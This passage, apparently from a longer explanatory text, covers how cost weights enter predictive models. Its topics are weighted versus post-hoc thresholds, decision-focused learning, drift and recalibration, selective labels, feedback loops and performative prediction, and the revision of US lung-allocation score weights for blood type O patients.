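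The weights still have to be applied either during training or after prediction. For pneumonia, Autor and colleagues also scored predictions from training without weights, with no later adjustment, and these did worse than predictions from weighted training.

The gains in utility are smaller and less certain, because a better probability helps only if it changes the classification. Pneumonia made up only 0.3% of the training images. If it was equally rare in the test images, there were about 55 cases. Each counted 99 times as much as an image without pneumonia, so a few X-rays could shift the score noticeably. The loss for cats fell by a large percentage, but it was already tiny, and the model classified almost everything correctly under both procedures.

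### Why weighted training might do worse

Autor and colleagues explain the result with an economic model of incentives. They treat training as two tasks, learning to tell cases apart and choosing what to output for each. Weighting gives the right incentive for the choice of output, but it can reduce the benefit of telling cases apart.

Suppose that half of a set of X-rays have a 5% chance of showing pneumonia and half have a 50% chance. A model that can't tell the two groups apart does best by predicting 27.5% for every X-ray. Learning the difference lowers its average log loss by 0.142. With 99:1 weights, scaled to average 1, learning the difference changes the model's output from 0.97 for every X-ray to 0.84 for the lower-risk group and 0.99 for the higher-risk group. That lowers the loss by only 0.013. Because training proceeds by small steps that reduce the loss, the weights leave a much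 weaker signal for learning to tell the groups apart.

Multiplying all the weights by ten would make the gain ten times as large, but Autor and colleagues argue that engineers would then have to reduce the step size to compensate. The same argument weakens the explanation, because part of the difference between 0.142 and 0.013 comes only from scale. The two gains are 24% and 20% of the loss before the model learns the difference.

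The distinction in the example also doesn't affect the decision, because a hospital with a 1% threshold would treat both groups. Weighting doesn't harm learning near the threshold, where telling patients at 0.2% from patients at 1.8% lowers the weighted loss by 0.0041 and the ordinary loss by 0.0037. The explanation works only if learning the broad distinctions also helps a network make the fine ones later. That is plausible for images, where the same visual features may serve both purposes, but the experiments can't confirm it because they compared only the models' performance.

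Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting increases the benefit of learning at extreme probabilities, and that weighted training could therefore suit tasks where early learning is very easy. In such a task, a model would learn the broad distinctions quickly, and most of what remained to learn might be where weighting helps.

The tests also cover only image classification, mostly with one extreme ratio and always with many classes. Three of the four economists had earlier studied the simpler question of whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, and they found only small effects. Vanderschueren and colleagues (2022), whom Autor and colleagues also cite, compared methods and concluded that including the costs in the final decision matters more than also including them in training. For a choice between two actions, such as whether to do a biopsy, the procedures may be about equally accurate.

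### Changing the weights without retraining

Applying the weights after prediction is practical even when it is no more accurate, because one model works for everyone, including the two men with biopsy thresholds of 9% and 20%. If the doctor with the inferred ratio of 9:1 decides that 3:1 is closer, the hospital raises the threshold from 10% to 25% and keeps the same model.

Some forms of weighted training require a new model whenever the costs change. MetaCost, which Pedro Domingos published in 1999, relabels each training case with the class that has the lowest expected cost and then trains the final model on the new labels. With simple class weights, engineers can convert the outputs back to probabilities and apply new weights, but the conversion can't recover distinctions that the model never learned.

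The advantage depends on good calibration near any threshold people might choose. A hospital that lowers its threshold from 25% to 1% needs to know that the model's estimates can distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%, a difference that may never have mattered before.

### Training on the decision

The case for using the decision in training is stronger when the model is too simple to represent the true relationship. Suppose a driver can take a motorway, which always takes 15 minutes, or a town road, which takes 10 + x² minutes at traffic level x. The model has to predict the time on the town road as a straight-line function of x.

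| Traffic level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual minutes on the town road | 10 | 11 | 14 | 19 | 26 |
| Line with the smallest squared error (8 + 4x) | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| A lower line (6 + 4x) | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |

The first line is the standard least-squares fit. At traffic level 2 it predicts 16 minutes, so the driver takes the motorway and loses a minute. No straight line fits every point. The lower line has more than twice the total squared error (34 against 14), but its errors never lead the driver to take the slower road.

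Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) proposed scoring predictions this way in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*. Their SPO loss measures how much worse the decision based on a prediction turns out than the best decision. The least-squares line has a loss of 1 minute at level 2 and zero elsewhere. Engineers can't easily train a model on this loss, because moving the prediction from 16 minutes to 15.5 leaves the driver on the motorway and the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't show that the change was in the right direction.

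They therefore derived a substitute, SPO+, which is never smaller than the SPO loss and changes gradually. For a choice between two roads it works out as

max(0, m − 2m̂),

where m is the number of minutes that the better road really saves and m̂ is the number that the model predicts it will save. At level 2 the town road saves 1 minute, but the least-squares line predicts that it will lose 1, so the SPO+ loss is 3. It falls to 2 if the prediction drops to 15.5 minutes, and reaches zero at 14.5.

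Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on simulated journeys across a grid with 40 road segments. They trained linear models to predict the travel cost of each segment from five features, and varied how curved the true relationship was. When it was straight or nearly straight, SPO+ and least squares performed about equally well, with least squares slightly better when the data were noisy. As the curvature increased, SPO+ generally led to the best routes. Random forests, a flexible method that can fit curves, mostly did badly with 100 or 1,000 training examples but matched SPO+ with 5,000. A more flexible model with enough data could therefore do as well as training on the decision. A second experiment, on choosing investments, showed a similar pattern, although the true relationship had to be more curved before SPO+ performed better.

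### Constraints and the choice of what to predict

Researchers now call this approach decision-focused learning. They use it mostly for problems in which one choice limits the others, such as planning delivery routes or filling a fixed number of hospital beds, so cases can't be decided separately with a single threshold. The usual alternative is to predict the unknown quantities as accurately as possible, then give the predictions to a solver, a program that finds the best plan. This corresponds to applying weights after prediction.

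Constraints can make some prediction errors harmless. If a clinic must admit exactly ten patients, adding the same amount to everyone's predicted benefit doesn't change who gets in. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) turned this into a training method in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*. They showed that, under certain conditions, the direction in which to adjust a prediction is the ordinary prediction error with the parts that don't affect the decision removed and the rest rescaled. These conditions include that a small change in the prediction doesn't alter which constraints are binding. In most of their tests, the method led to better decisions than the others they tried, and the advantage lasted when the constraints shifted.

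Constraints alone don't give decision-focused learning an advantage, however. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, a 2023 paper, shows mathematically that ordinary estimation followed by optimisation leads to better decisions when the type of model can represent the truth and there is enough data, even in constrained problems. Training on the decision does better when the model can't represent the truth. Liu's tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) explains that a decision loss discards much of the information in the data. In the driving example, the driver takes the motorway whether the prediction is 16 or 24 minutes, so the decision loss treats the two predictions as equally good. Ignoring such differences helps a model that can't fit all the true times, but it slows learning in a model that can.

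Ordinary prediction can also fail because it predicts the wrong quantity. Suppose a loaf costs a baker $1 to make and running out costs $4 for each customer turned away. The baker should make enough to meet demand on 75% of days, since (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75, but can't work out how many loaves that is from a forecast of average demand alone. Liu uses this type of problem to show that an accurate average may not be enough. A forecast of how likely each level of demand is would be enough, and the baker could keep using it if the cost of running out fell to $2 and the target dropped to 50%. A model trained to predict only the 75% level would need retraining.

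*Diffusion-DFL*, a 2025 paper, found that training on the decision beat ordinary training on all three of its tasks. In the investment task, a decision-focused model that made single-number predictions earned a return of 0.07%, while one that predicted a range of outcomes earned nearly 4%. Since both models were trained on the decision, most of that gain came from representing the uncertainty.

### The cost of decision-focused training

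Many decision-focused methods run the solver every time they adjust the model, which can be slow for a large routing problem. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (Wan and Liu, 2026) describes a method that avoids this for problems where the total cost is a weighted sum of the predicted quantities. Multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive number leaves the best plan unchanged, so the method trains the model to predict only the relative sizes of the costs. It also gives more weight to examples where the true costs are large, because a bad plan does more harm there. The decisions were about as good as those from leading methods, and training was orders of magnitude faster.

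SPO+ is a form of weighted training that seems to work. The X-ray results don't count against it, or against weighting in simpler models, because Autor and colleagues tested only weighted log loss and used large networks that can fit complicated patterns. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Heyuan Liu and Paul Grigas, 2021) also reports that SPO+ compared well with standard measures of prediction error on a classification task where some errors counted more than others.

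Training on the decision can still tie a model to the conditions it was trained under. If roadworks lengthen the motorway trip to 23 minutes, the least-squares line still leads to the faster road at every traffic level. The lower line, which always led to the faster road before the roadworks, predicts 22 minutes on the town road in the heaviest traffic, so the driver takes it and arrives 3 minutes later than by motorway. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest combining the decision loss with squared error to keep predictions closer to actual outcomes, and *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) develops a similar combination. Someone then has to decide how much accuracy to give up for better decisions under the current weights, which depends on how soon those weights or the available options are likely to change.

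## How outcomes correct the predictions

A model that was accurate when a hospital installed it can become inaccurate as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. To correct it, the hospital has to keep recording what happens after staff act on the model's risk predictions, and engineers have to compare those predictions with the outcomes and update the model. The value weights can stay the same, though outcomes may also lead people to revise them.

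Outcome feedback works well for weather forecasts because everyone sees the next day's weather and the forecast doesn't affect it. In medicine, lending and criminal justice, some outcomes are never observed, some take years to appear, and some change because of the prediction.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in the cases a model receives or in how their features relate to the outcome. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of drift on a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. They trained the model on 133,814 visits to a Western Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

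The model still ranked patients well in the later years, with an average AUC of 0.875 compared with 0.860 on the training data, but its calibration got worse. If the hospital had added up the predicted risks to forecast how many beds it needed, it would have been wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day, compared with almost none in the training data. Someone who monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem. Retraining every three or six months reduced the error to between 4 and 4.5 beds, with no clear difference between the two schedules. The error still grew over the six years, perhaps because each retraining used all the earlier data, so recent changes had little influence.

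Engineers can look for changes in the patients before any outcomes arrive. A common measure is the population stability index. For each category of a feature, it multiplies the change in the category's share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old one, and adds up the results. If the share of patients arriving by ambulance rises from 20% to 40%, the index is 0.20. Williams and colleagues treat 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate instability and anything higher as severe. The patients' main complaint scored above 0.25 in all but one quarter. Engineers can tell from a high score that the patients have changed, but not whether the predictions are wrong.

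Old data can also describe conditions that people have deliberately changed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses "zombie predictions" in bail decisions, where a model trained before a reform overestimates risk because new services have reduced rearrests.

### Recalibration

If a model still ranks cases well, engineers can keep it and adjust its probabilities. The simplest adjustment changes the intercept, which multiplies the odds of every prediction by the same number. Halving the odds turns a 10% risk into about 5% and a 50% risk into about 33%.

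Engineers can also adjust the slope, which moves predictions further apart or closer together. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* describes intensive-care models whose predictions were so bunched together that they needed slopes of about 3. With a slope of 3 and the same intercept, a prediction of 40% becomes 23% and a prediction of 60% becomes 77%. The paper recommends that each hospital fit the slope and intercept to 6 to 12 months of its own admissions and check them every quarter.

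Refitting the whole model is more flexible but needs more data. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, took a score fitted to a 2015 survey of US school students and updated it for four later surveys. In all 50 repetitions with only 250 new responses, adjusting the intercept worked better than refitting. About one student in ten reported an attempt, so 250 responses contained only about 25 attempts from which to re-estimate the effects of 14 questions. Even adjusting the intercept took a fair amount of data, meeting the researchers' calibration standard in 76–88% of repetitions with 1,000 responses and in 92–100% with 2,000.

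A model that overestimates every risk affects decisions in the same way as a higher cost ratio, so staff can mistake one problem for the other. If a model doubles everyone's odds and staff notice too many false alarms, recalibrating it or lowering the ratio in the software from 10:1 to 5:1 would lead to the same decisions. But if staff lower the ratio and an engineer later recalibrates the model, the hospital's decisions will reflect a ratio of 5:1 instead of the intended 10:1. Staff should therefore check the calibration before they change the ratio.

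### Outcomes that nobody sees

A court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have missed a hearing, so the New York bail data lack those outcomes. The recorded outcomes depend on earlier decisions and aren't a random sample of cases. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

The weights help determine which outcomes are missing. Suppose a lender accepts applicants whose risk of default is below 10%, which treats a default as 9 times as bad as turning away a good customer. After a bad year, it decides that a default is 19 times as bad and lowers the limit to 5%. The economy then recovers. The lender's model still gives 10,000 applicants a year a risk between 5% and 10%, with an average of 7.5%, but only 4% of them would default. Under the old limit, the lender would have made these loans, seen 400 defaults instead of the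 predicted 750, and corrected the model. Under the new limit, it makes none of them, so it cannot learn from later data that the model overestimated the applicants' risk, or that their actual default rate is low enough to accept them even with the new weights.

Underestimates of risk are easier to correct than overestimates. If the model predicts a 3% risk of default for people whose true risk is 8%, the lender makes the loans and sees the defaults. A lender that learns only from its own loans gets no such evidence about the people it rejects, so it tends to stay too cautious about them. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review of such feedback, describes the extreme case, in which a group disappears from the training data.

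D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem from consulting for a company that made very small loans. D'Amour could test a rule stricter than the loan officers' decisions, because the officers had made the loans that the rule would refuse. D'Amour could not test a more lenient rule this way, because it would have approved people who never got a loan, and the company had no record of whether they would have repaid one.

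Delay adds to the problem, since a borrower may default years after the decision. Lenders therefore also react to early signs of trouble, but these signs can be misleading. Upstart, a US company whose models approve and price loans, had records of more than 98 million repayments by November 2025, with about 105,000 more due each day. According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), its models approved fewer people and raised interest rates that summer in response to economic signals. The company's conversion rate fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in a quarter, and the signals then fell back.

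Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, told investors that the model was "maybe overreacting", while the company's press release said the platform was "performing exactly as designed". Both statements could be true. Girouard also said that overreacting was better than underreacting, which is a judgement about the relative costs of the two errors. An analyst quoted in American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* found the company's explanation confusing and out of line with the rest of the market. Upstart has since changed its calibration method and expects the change to halve the unwanted monthly swings. Repayments will show whether Upstart priced that summer's loans well, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

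### Recovering the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to accept a few randomly chosen applicants whom the rule would reject. Suppose the lender in the example earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $1,900 on each default, so it breaks even at a default risk of 5%. If applicants with a predicted risk of 7.5% do default at that rate, each random loan to them loses $50 on average.

The lender could start with 200 loans, at an expected cost of $10,000 if the model is right. It should see about 15 defaults if the model is right and 8 if the true risk is 4%, but it would see about 10 at the break-even risk, which is too close to 8 to distinguish reliably. With 2,000 loans, it would expect 80 defaults at a 4% risk and 100 at the break-even risk. That difference is fairly informative, but the expected cost is $100,000 if the model is right. If the risk is really 4%, lending to all 10,000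 applicants would earn $200,000 a year. The experiment is worthwhile only if the lender thinks the model has a reasonable chance of being wrong. Defaults also harm the borrowers. A court could hardly run a similar experiment by releasing dangerous defendants at random to improve its data.

A cheaper method is to guess the missing outcomes. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tested such guesses against a sample of loans that a lender had approved at random. Adding inferred outcomes for some rejected applicants to the training data improved the model only modestly. Correcting the way the lender evaluated its model helped more. Tests on accepted applicants alone tend to make a model look too good, because they leave out the applicants it scored as riskiest. The corrected evaluation combined accepted applicants' outcomes with prior estimates for the rejected ones,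 and using it to choose an acceptance rate could raise profit by about 8%.

Comparing lenient and strict judges, as Rambachan did to test judges' beliefs, can also test a model without releasing anyone at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues call their version contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 15 miss court. A stricter judge with similar cases releases 70 of 100, and 11 miss court. An analyst uses the model to pick the 20 riskiest of the 90 defendants the lenient judge released. If 9 of those 20 missed court, detaining all 20 would have left 70 people released and 6 missed appearances, compared with the stricter judge's 11.

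This method requires nothing extra if the court already assigns cases at random, but it can't evaluate a rule more lenient than the most lenient judge. It also becomes less reliable if the model would release many of the people whom that judge detained. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some people never appear in the data because every expert would make the same decision about them. A lender that uses one model with one limit has no lenient officer whose decisions it can learn from.

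Analysts who don't want to guess can calculate bounds on the default rate. Suppose loan officers and a new model would both accept 6,000 applicants, of whom 240 default, and the model would also accept 1,000 whom the officers rejected. The default rate under the model would be 3.4% if none of the 1,000 defaulted and 17.7% if all of them did. That range is too wide for most decisions. If the analyst assumes that the 1,000 are at least as risky as the 6,000 but no more than three times as risky, the range shrinks to between 4.0% and 5.1%. The conclusion depends on that assumption, which the lender can't test with its own records.

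Combining the records of two groups of officers can narrow the bounds without such an assumption. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials that randomly assign applicants to the two groups. Suppose the model would accept 50 of every 100 applicants in each group. Of those 50, 29 repaid and 1 defaulted under strict officers, while 26 repaid and 6 defaulted under lenient officers. At least 29 of the 50 would therefore repay and at least 6 would default, which leaves 15 unknown. The lenient officers' records alone would leave 18 unknown.

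### Runaway feedback

In the lending example, the missing outcomes left an error uncorrected, but missing outcomes can also make an error grow. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with a mathematical model of police patrols and with simulations, but did not measure it in a real police force.

In a model by Ensign and colleagues, software sends an officer to one of two areas each day, with a probability proportional to the crimes recorded there so far. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. If patrols were proportional to crime, B would get about 52% of them. But with 52% of the patrols, 55% of new crime records would come from B, because it has both more visits and more crime per visit. The software then sends more patrols to B, which raises its share of the records again.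 Ensign and colleagues proved that B eventually gets all the patrols. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the split settles at a random value that depends on the initial records.

They then simulated patrols using past police records and estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Of the patrols split between the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the first area should have received 56.7%, but its share rose to 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error without removing it. When the researchers simulated PredPol, a commercial program that police used, its patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right figure.

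The loop arises because the software counts the crimes that officers find without allowing for how often they looked. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the records. If 90% of patrols go to B, the software ignores 90% of the crimes that officers find there and 10% of those they find in A. In the simulations, this brought the shares close to the correct ones, but it leaves the software with fewer records to learn from. The researchers also warn that the remedy may fail unless officers find crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to how much crime there is.

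### Predictions that change the outcome

The patrols in that model affected what the police recorded but not how much crime there was. A bank's predictions can affect the outcome itself. If the bank predicts a high risk of default, it may charge the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction* and call such predictions performative.

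Suppose 4% of a group of customers would default at the basic interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises their default rate by half a point. If the bank predicts 4%, then 6% default. It retrains the model and predicts 6%, but 7% default. After more rounds, the prediction settles at 8%, which matches the actual default rate. The model is now performatively stable, meaning that no other model would fit the data that arise while this one is in use any better, so retraining would give the same model.

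A stable model can still lead to bad decisions. The 8% prediction is perfectly calibrated, but half of the defaults happen because the bank charges more interest. A calibration check does not show whether the extra interest is worth the extra defaults, because that depends on the bank's weights.

A model trained to minimise prediction error while taking account of its own influence could become more accurate by causing more defaults. Suppose that in a riskier group the default rate is 45% plus 0.3 times the predicted risk, which has the same form as an example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper. The stable prediction is about 64%, with an average squared error of 0.230. If the bank predicts 75% instead, 67.5% of the group default and the error falls to 0.225. The predictions are no longer calibrated, but the error is lower because outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is further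 from 50%.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, retraining leads to a stable model if the predictions affect the data weakly enough. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points to the default rate instead of half a point, the bank's predictions would keep rising. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop this. For example, with a penalty that halves each new estimate, the prediction settles at 5% while 10% of the customers default, so the bank would have to correct the prediction before comparing it with a threshold. If predictions affect all customers equally strongly, the penalised model still ranks them correctly by the part of their risk that doesn't depend on the model.

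Hardt also shows how to estimate that part from two rounds of retraining. In the first example, the prediction rose from 4% to 6% and then to 7%. The second rise was half the first, so each point added to the prediction raises the default rate by half a point. The original 4% prediction therefore added 2 points to the 6% default rate that followed, and the default rate at the basic interest rate is the remaining 4%. The bank could learn this without experimenting on its customers, provided that nothing else changed between the rounds. If a recession also raised defaults, the estimate would be wrong.

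It's unclear how strong such feedback usually is. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) found it relatively mild in two practical settings, although estimation errors from each retraining also carried over into the next. Feedback can also make a prediction less likely to come true. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of drivers avoiding a road because a navigation system predicts congestion there.

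In medicine, doctors usually try to prevent the illness a model predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of those illnesses. The records show only 20 ill patients, so the model seems to have raised 80 false alarms instead of 50. If engineers retrain it on these records, it will predict lower risks for similar patients, and doctors may stop treating them. The threshold formula requires the risk without treatment, which the records no longer show.

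Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026). When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the share of alerts that were correct appeared about 65% lower than it was. A hospital could avoid the bias by withholding the predictions for randomly chosen patients, but those patients might miss treatment they need. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many illnesses the extra treatment prevented and add them back. In the example, adding 30 to the 20 recorded illnesses gives the correct 50. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, so a hospital that thought its doctors had prevented 20 illnesses would conclude that only 40 of the 100 alerts were correct.

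## How outcomes lead people to revise the weights

Outcomes alone can't show that a weight was wrong, though they can show that a probability was. Suppose a clinic treats a missed cancer as ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and after a year its doctors have done 400 unnecessary biopsies. The staff can see from that figure what their ratio led to, but they still have to decide whether the cancers they found were worth that many unnecessary biopsies.

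Staff who are unhappy with the 400 biopsies could have any of three reasons for changing something:

- The forecast was wrong. They expected 200 unnecessary biopsies, and they would have chosen a different ratio if they had known.
- They have learned something about what they value. They expected 400, but they hadn't realised how much they would mind putting that many healthy people through the procedure.
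- Circumstances have changed. A new treatment cures cancers that doctors find late, so missing one does less harm than it did when the staff chose the ratio.

These are easy to confuse because lowering the ratio reduces the number of biopsies in every case. The US rules for allocating donor lungs show how hard they can be to distinguish.

### Choosing the weights for donor lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets these rules. Until 2023, it sorted patients into groups by distance and blood type and ranked them by medical need within each group. A patient 248 nautical miles from the donor could therefore come ahead of a sicker one at 252. On 9 March 2023, OPTN replaced the groups with a composite score out of 100, and it has since changed the weights:

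| Objective | Weight in March 2023 | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over a year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Priority for children | 20 | 18.89 |
| Priority for past living donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Hard-to-match blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Hard-to-match antibodies | 5 | 4.72 |
| Hard-to-match height | 5 | 4.72 |
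| Short distance from the donor | 10 | 15 |

OPTN began by asking people involved in lung transplantation to compare the objectives, partly through the analytic hierarchy process. Their answers settled the weights for children, past donors and patients who are hard to match. For the other three objectives, OPTN's lung committee wanted to see the likely consequences before choosing weights. In *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system on US lung transplantation* (2022), Valapour, Lehr and colleagues simulated six combinations of weights on patients who were waiting for a transplant in 2018 and 2019.

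In simulations, the old rules led to 435 deaths on the waiting list. With a weight of 10 on distance, deaths fell to 260 if urgency and survival after a transplant counted equally, and to 231 if urgency counted twice as much. Raising the weight to 20 increased these figures to 280 and 247. The Organ Donation Alliance's presentation *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) reports that a weight of 10 also gave the smallest differences in transplant rates between regions.

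OPTN gave equal weight to survival on the waiting list and survival after transplant, and a weight of 10 to distance. It accepted 29 more simulated deaths on the waiting list than under other weights it could have chosen, in return for more lungs going to the people likely to live longest with them. The simulation quantified this tradeoff but couldn't show whether it was the right one.

The committee also considered giving more weight to blood type. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used optimisation to estimate how this would affect each group. But the simulations already predicted a large rise in transplants for patients with blood type O, from 1.54 to at least 1.84 for each year a patient spent waiting. The committee worried that extra points would disadvantage everyone else, so it left the weight at 5.

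### The fall in type O transplants

Patients with type O blood can generally take lungs only from type O donors, who are half of all donors. Type B patients can use 62% of donors, type A patients 86%, and type AB patients all of them. The old rules usually offered lungs to patients with the donor's own blood type first. The new score gave points for being hard to match instead. If x is the share of donors a patient can't use, the patient received

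5 × (100^x − 1) / 99

points. The steep curve saved most of the points for patients who can use almost no donors, but no blood type is that restrictive. Type O patients, with x at 0.5, got 0.455 points. Blood type officially had a weight of 5, but in practice it could never make a difference of even half a point.

Three months later, transplants for type O patients had fallen from 308 to 276, while transplants for every other blood type had risen. In *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, OPTN's proposal for fixing the problem, Swanner (2023) reports that type O patients were still about half of those waiting but received 35% of transplants, down from 46% under the old rules. Their share of type O lungs fell from 86% to 68%. They were also waiting longer and were sicker than other patients by the time they got a transplant.

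Staff at the national transplant registry looked for the reason and found a mistake in the 2021 simulation. The simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so many of the extra type O transplants it predicted could not have happened. The computer system that allocates real lungs did check blood types correctly, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating Scale*.

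### Repairing a forecast by changing the points

The committee had always wanted the new score to help patients who are hard to match, but it had chosen the points based on a simulation's wrong prediction. OPTN used the simulation only to choose the rules, so correcting it would not have given anyone a lung, and the committee had to correct the points themselves.

It kept the official weight at 5 and changed the scale. The new formula first divides x by 0.5, so that type O patients score 1, and then applies a gentler curve:

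5 × (25^(x/0.5) − 1) / 24.

| Blood type | Original points | Points from September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.455 | 5.000 |
| B | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

The advantage of type O over type AB became 11 times as large, although blood type still had a weight of 5. As with the rents and break-ins in swing weighting, the effect of a weight depends on the range of scores it multiplies.

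The effect is easier to judge as a trade-off against urgency. Suppose a type O patient is certain to survive the next year without a transplant, and a type A patient differs only in blood type and urgency. Under the original points, a type O lung would have gone to the type A patient if that patient could expect to live less than about 327 days of that year without a transplant. Under the new points, the threshold is about 170 days. A committee could calculate this trade-off without a simulation and ask its members whether they agree with it.

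The committee considered 11 scales and tested them with a corrected simulator and by re-ranking patients for past donors. It rejected two scales that tied the points to how urgent recent patients had been, because it would have had to keep updating them. A linear scale would have given types A and B more points too, but it raised the estimated median distance between donor and recipient to 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 for the chosen scale. OPTN allowed two weeks for public comment, much less than usual, and the new points took effect on 27 September 2023.

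### Whether the new points worked

Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared transplant rates in the 200 or so days before the change with those in the 200 after it. They adjusted for patients' urgency, height, antibodies, expected survival and hospital. The rate for type O patients rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 47%), from 40% to 52% of the pre-change rate for similar type A patients. No other blood type's rate changed significantly.

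Lyden and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if OPTN had used the new points from the start. They held the total number of transplants fixed, since changing the ranking doesn't increase the supply of lungs.

| Blood type | Change in transplants | Change in deaths while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| O | +57.8 | −4.6 |
| A | −48.5 | +4.1 |
| B | −9.5 | +0.7 |
| AB | about 0 | about 0 |

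Total deaths came to about 105 with either set of points. The new points gave more lungs to type O patients, and fewer of them died, but deaths among other patients rose by about as much. The number of deaths alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the new points. The case for the change is that people shouldn't have a worse chance because of their blood type. The committee held this value before it saw any results.

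The change also unintentionally narrowed the gap in transplant rates between taller and shorter patients. Patients who were 175 cm tall got transplants at 1.65 times the rate of those who were 160 cm before the change and 1.42 times afterwards, even though the points for height stayed the same. In a composite score, changing one item alters how much every other item affects the ranking, and Lyden and colleagues warn that the results may be counterintuitive.

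Doctors had noticed the problem with the original points too. They can ask a national board to raise a patient's score, and the number of listings with at least one such request rose from 169 in the year before the composite score took effect to 307 in the year after. Weiss and Hawkins (2024) report in *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report* that monthly requests fell after the September change and then levelled off. A jump in requests to override a score is a useful early sign that its weights don't match what the people using it want.

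### What a before-and-after comparison can't show

The first year's overall results look good. Weiss and Hawkins report that transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years, where one patient-year is one person waiting for a year. The combined rate of deaths and removals from the list because a patient had become too ill fell from 24 to 17, and the 95% confidence intervals for those rates, 21 to 28 and 15 to 20, don't overlap.

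We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the new score. Lung transplants rose by 11%, from 2,741 to 3,047, but doctors used almost the same share of donors' lungs, so most of the extra transplants must have come from an increase in donors. Valapour and colleagues had predicted that the score would slightly lower the overall transplant rate. The fall in deaths fits their forecast better, since they expected a large one, but having more donors would also have lowered deaths. The blood type points also changed about six and a half months into the year, so the figures combine results from two versions of the score.

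Lyden and colleagues had a stronger design because they compared two short periods under almost the same rules. They still couldn't rule out the effects of other changes, such as hospitals recovering more lungs from type O donors starting in February 2024. The results were similar when they used only the first four months of each period, before that increase began.

The choice of measure matters as much as the design. These are the rates for types O and A per 100 patient-years:

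| | Before the score | Original points | New points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type O transplants | 256 | 218 | 263 |
| Type A transplants | 324 | 470 | 437 |
| Type O deaths and removals | 26 | 17 | 18 |
| Type A deaths and removals | 20 | 15 | 17 |

Type O patients' death rate was lower under the original points than under the old rules, even though they were getting fewer transplants. The numbers are small and the intervals overlap, but someone who looked only at deaths might have seen nothing to repair. Under the new points, type O patients were still much further behind type A than they had been under the old rules, but the type O transplant rate alone would suggest that their earlier position had been restored.

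OPTN (2025) later found the same pattern when it compared the two years after the blood type change with the last two years of the old rules. All blood types had higher transplant rates and shorter waits, and deaths had fallen significantly for types O and B, but type O had the smallest gain in transplants. Whether that calls for another revision depends on whether the goal is for type O patients to be better off than they were or as well off as everyone else.

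The lung committee thought it did, and in October 2025 it planned to increase the priority of type O patients again. In simulations that raised the weight on blood type to as much as 50%, the gap narrowed but did not close, and total deaths and travel distances stayed about the same.

### Using a weight to change behaviour

OPTN's board told the committee to first address the skipping of patients on the ranked list. Organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, sometimes do this, often because time is running out. The weights have their intended effect only if these organisations follow the list. About 15% of lungs went to someone out of order in 2024. The federal agency that oversees OPTN said skipping had increased when the composite score came in, especially in areas where lungs now travelled further. Type O patients received 87% of type O lungs when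 organisations followed the list and 78% when they didn't.

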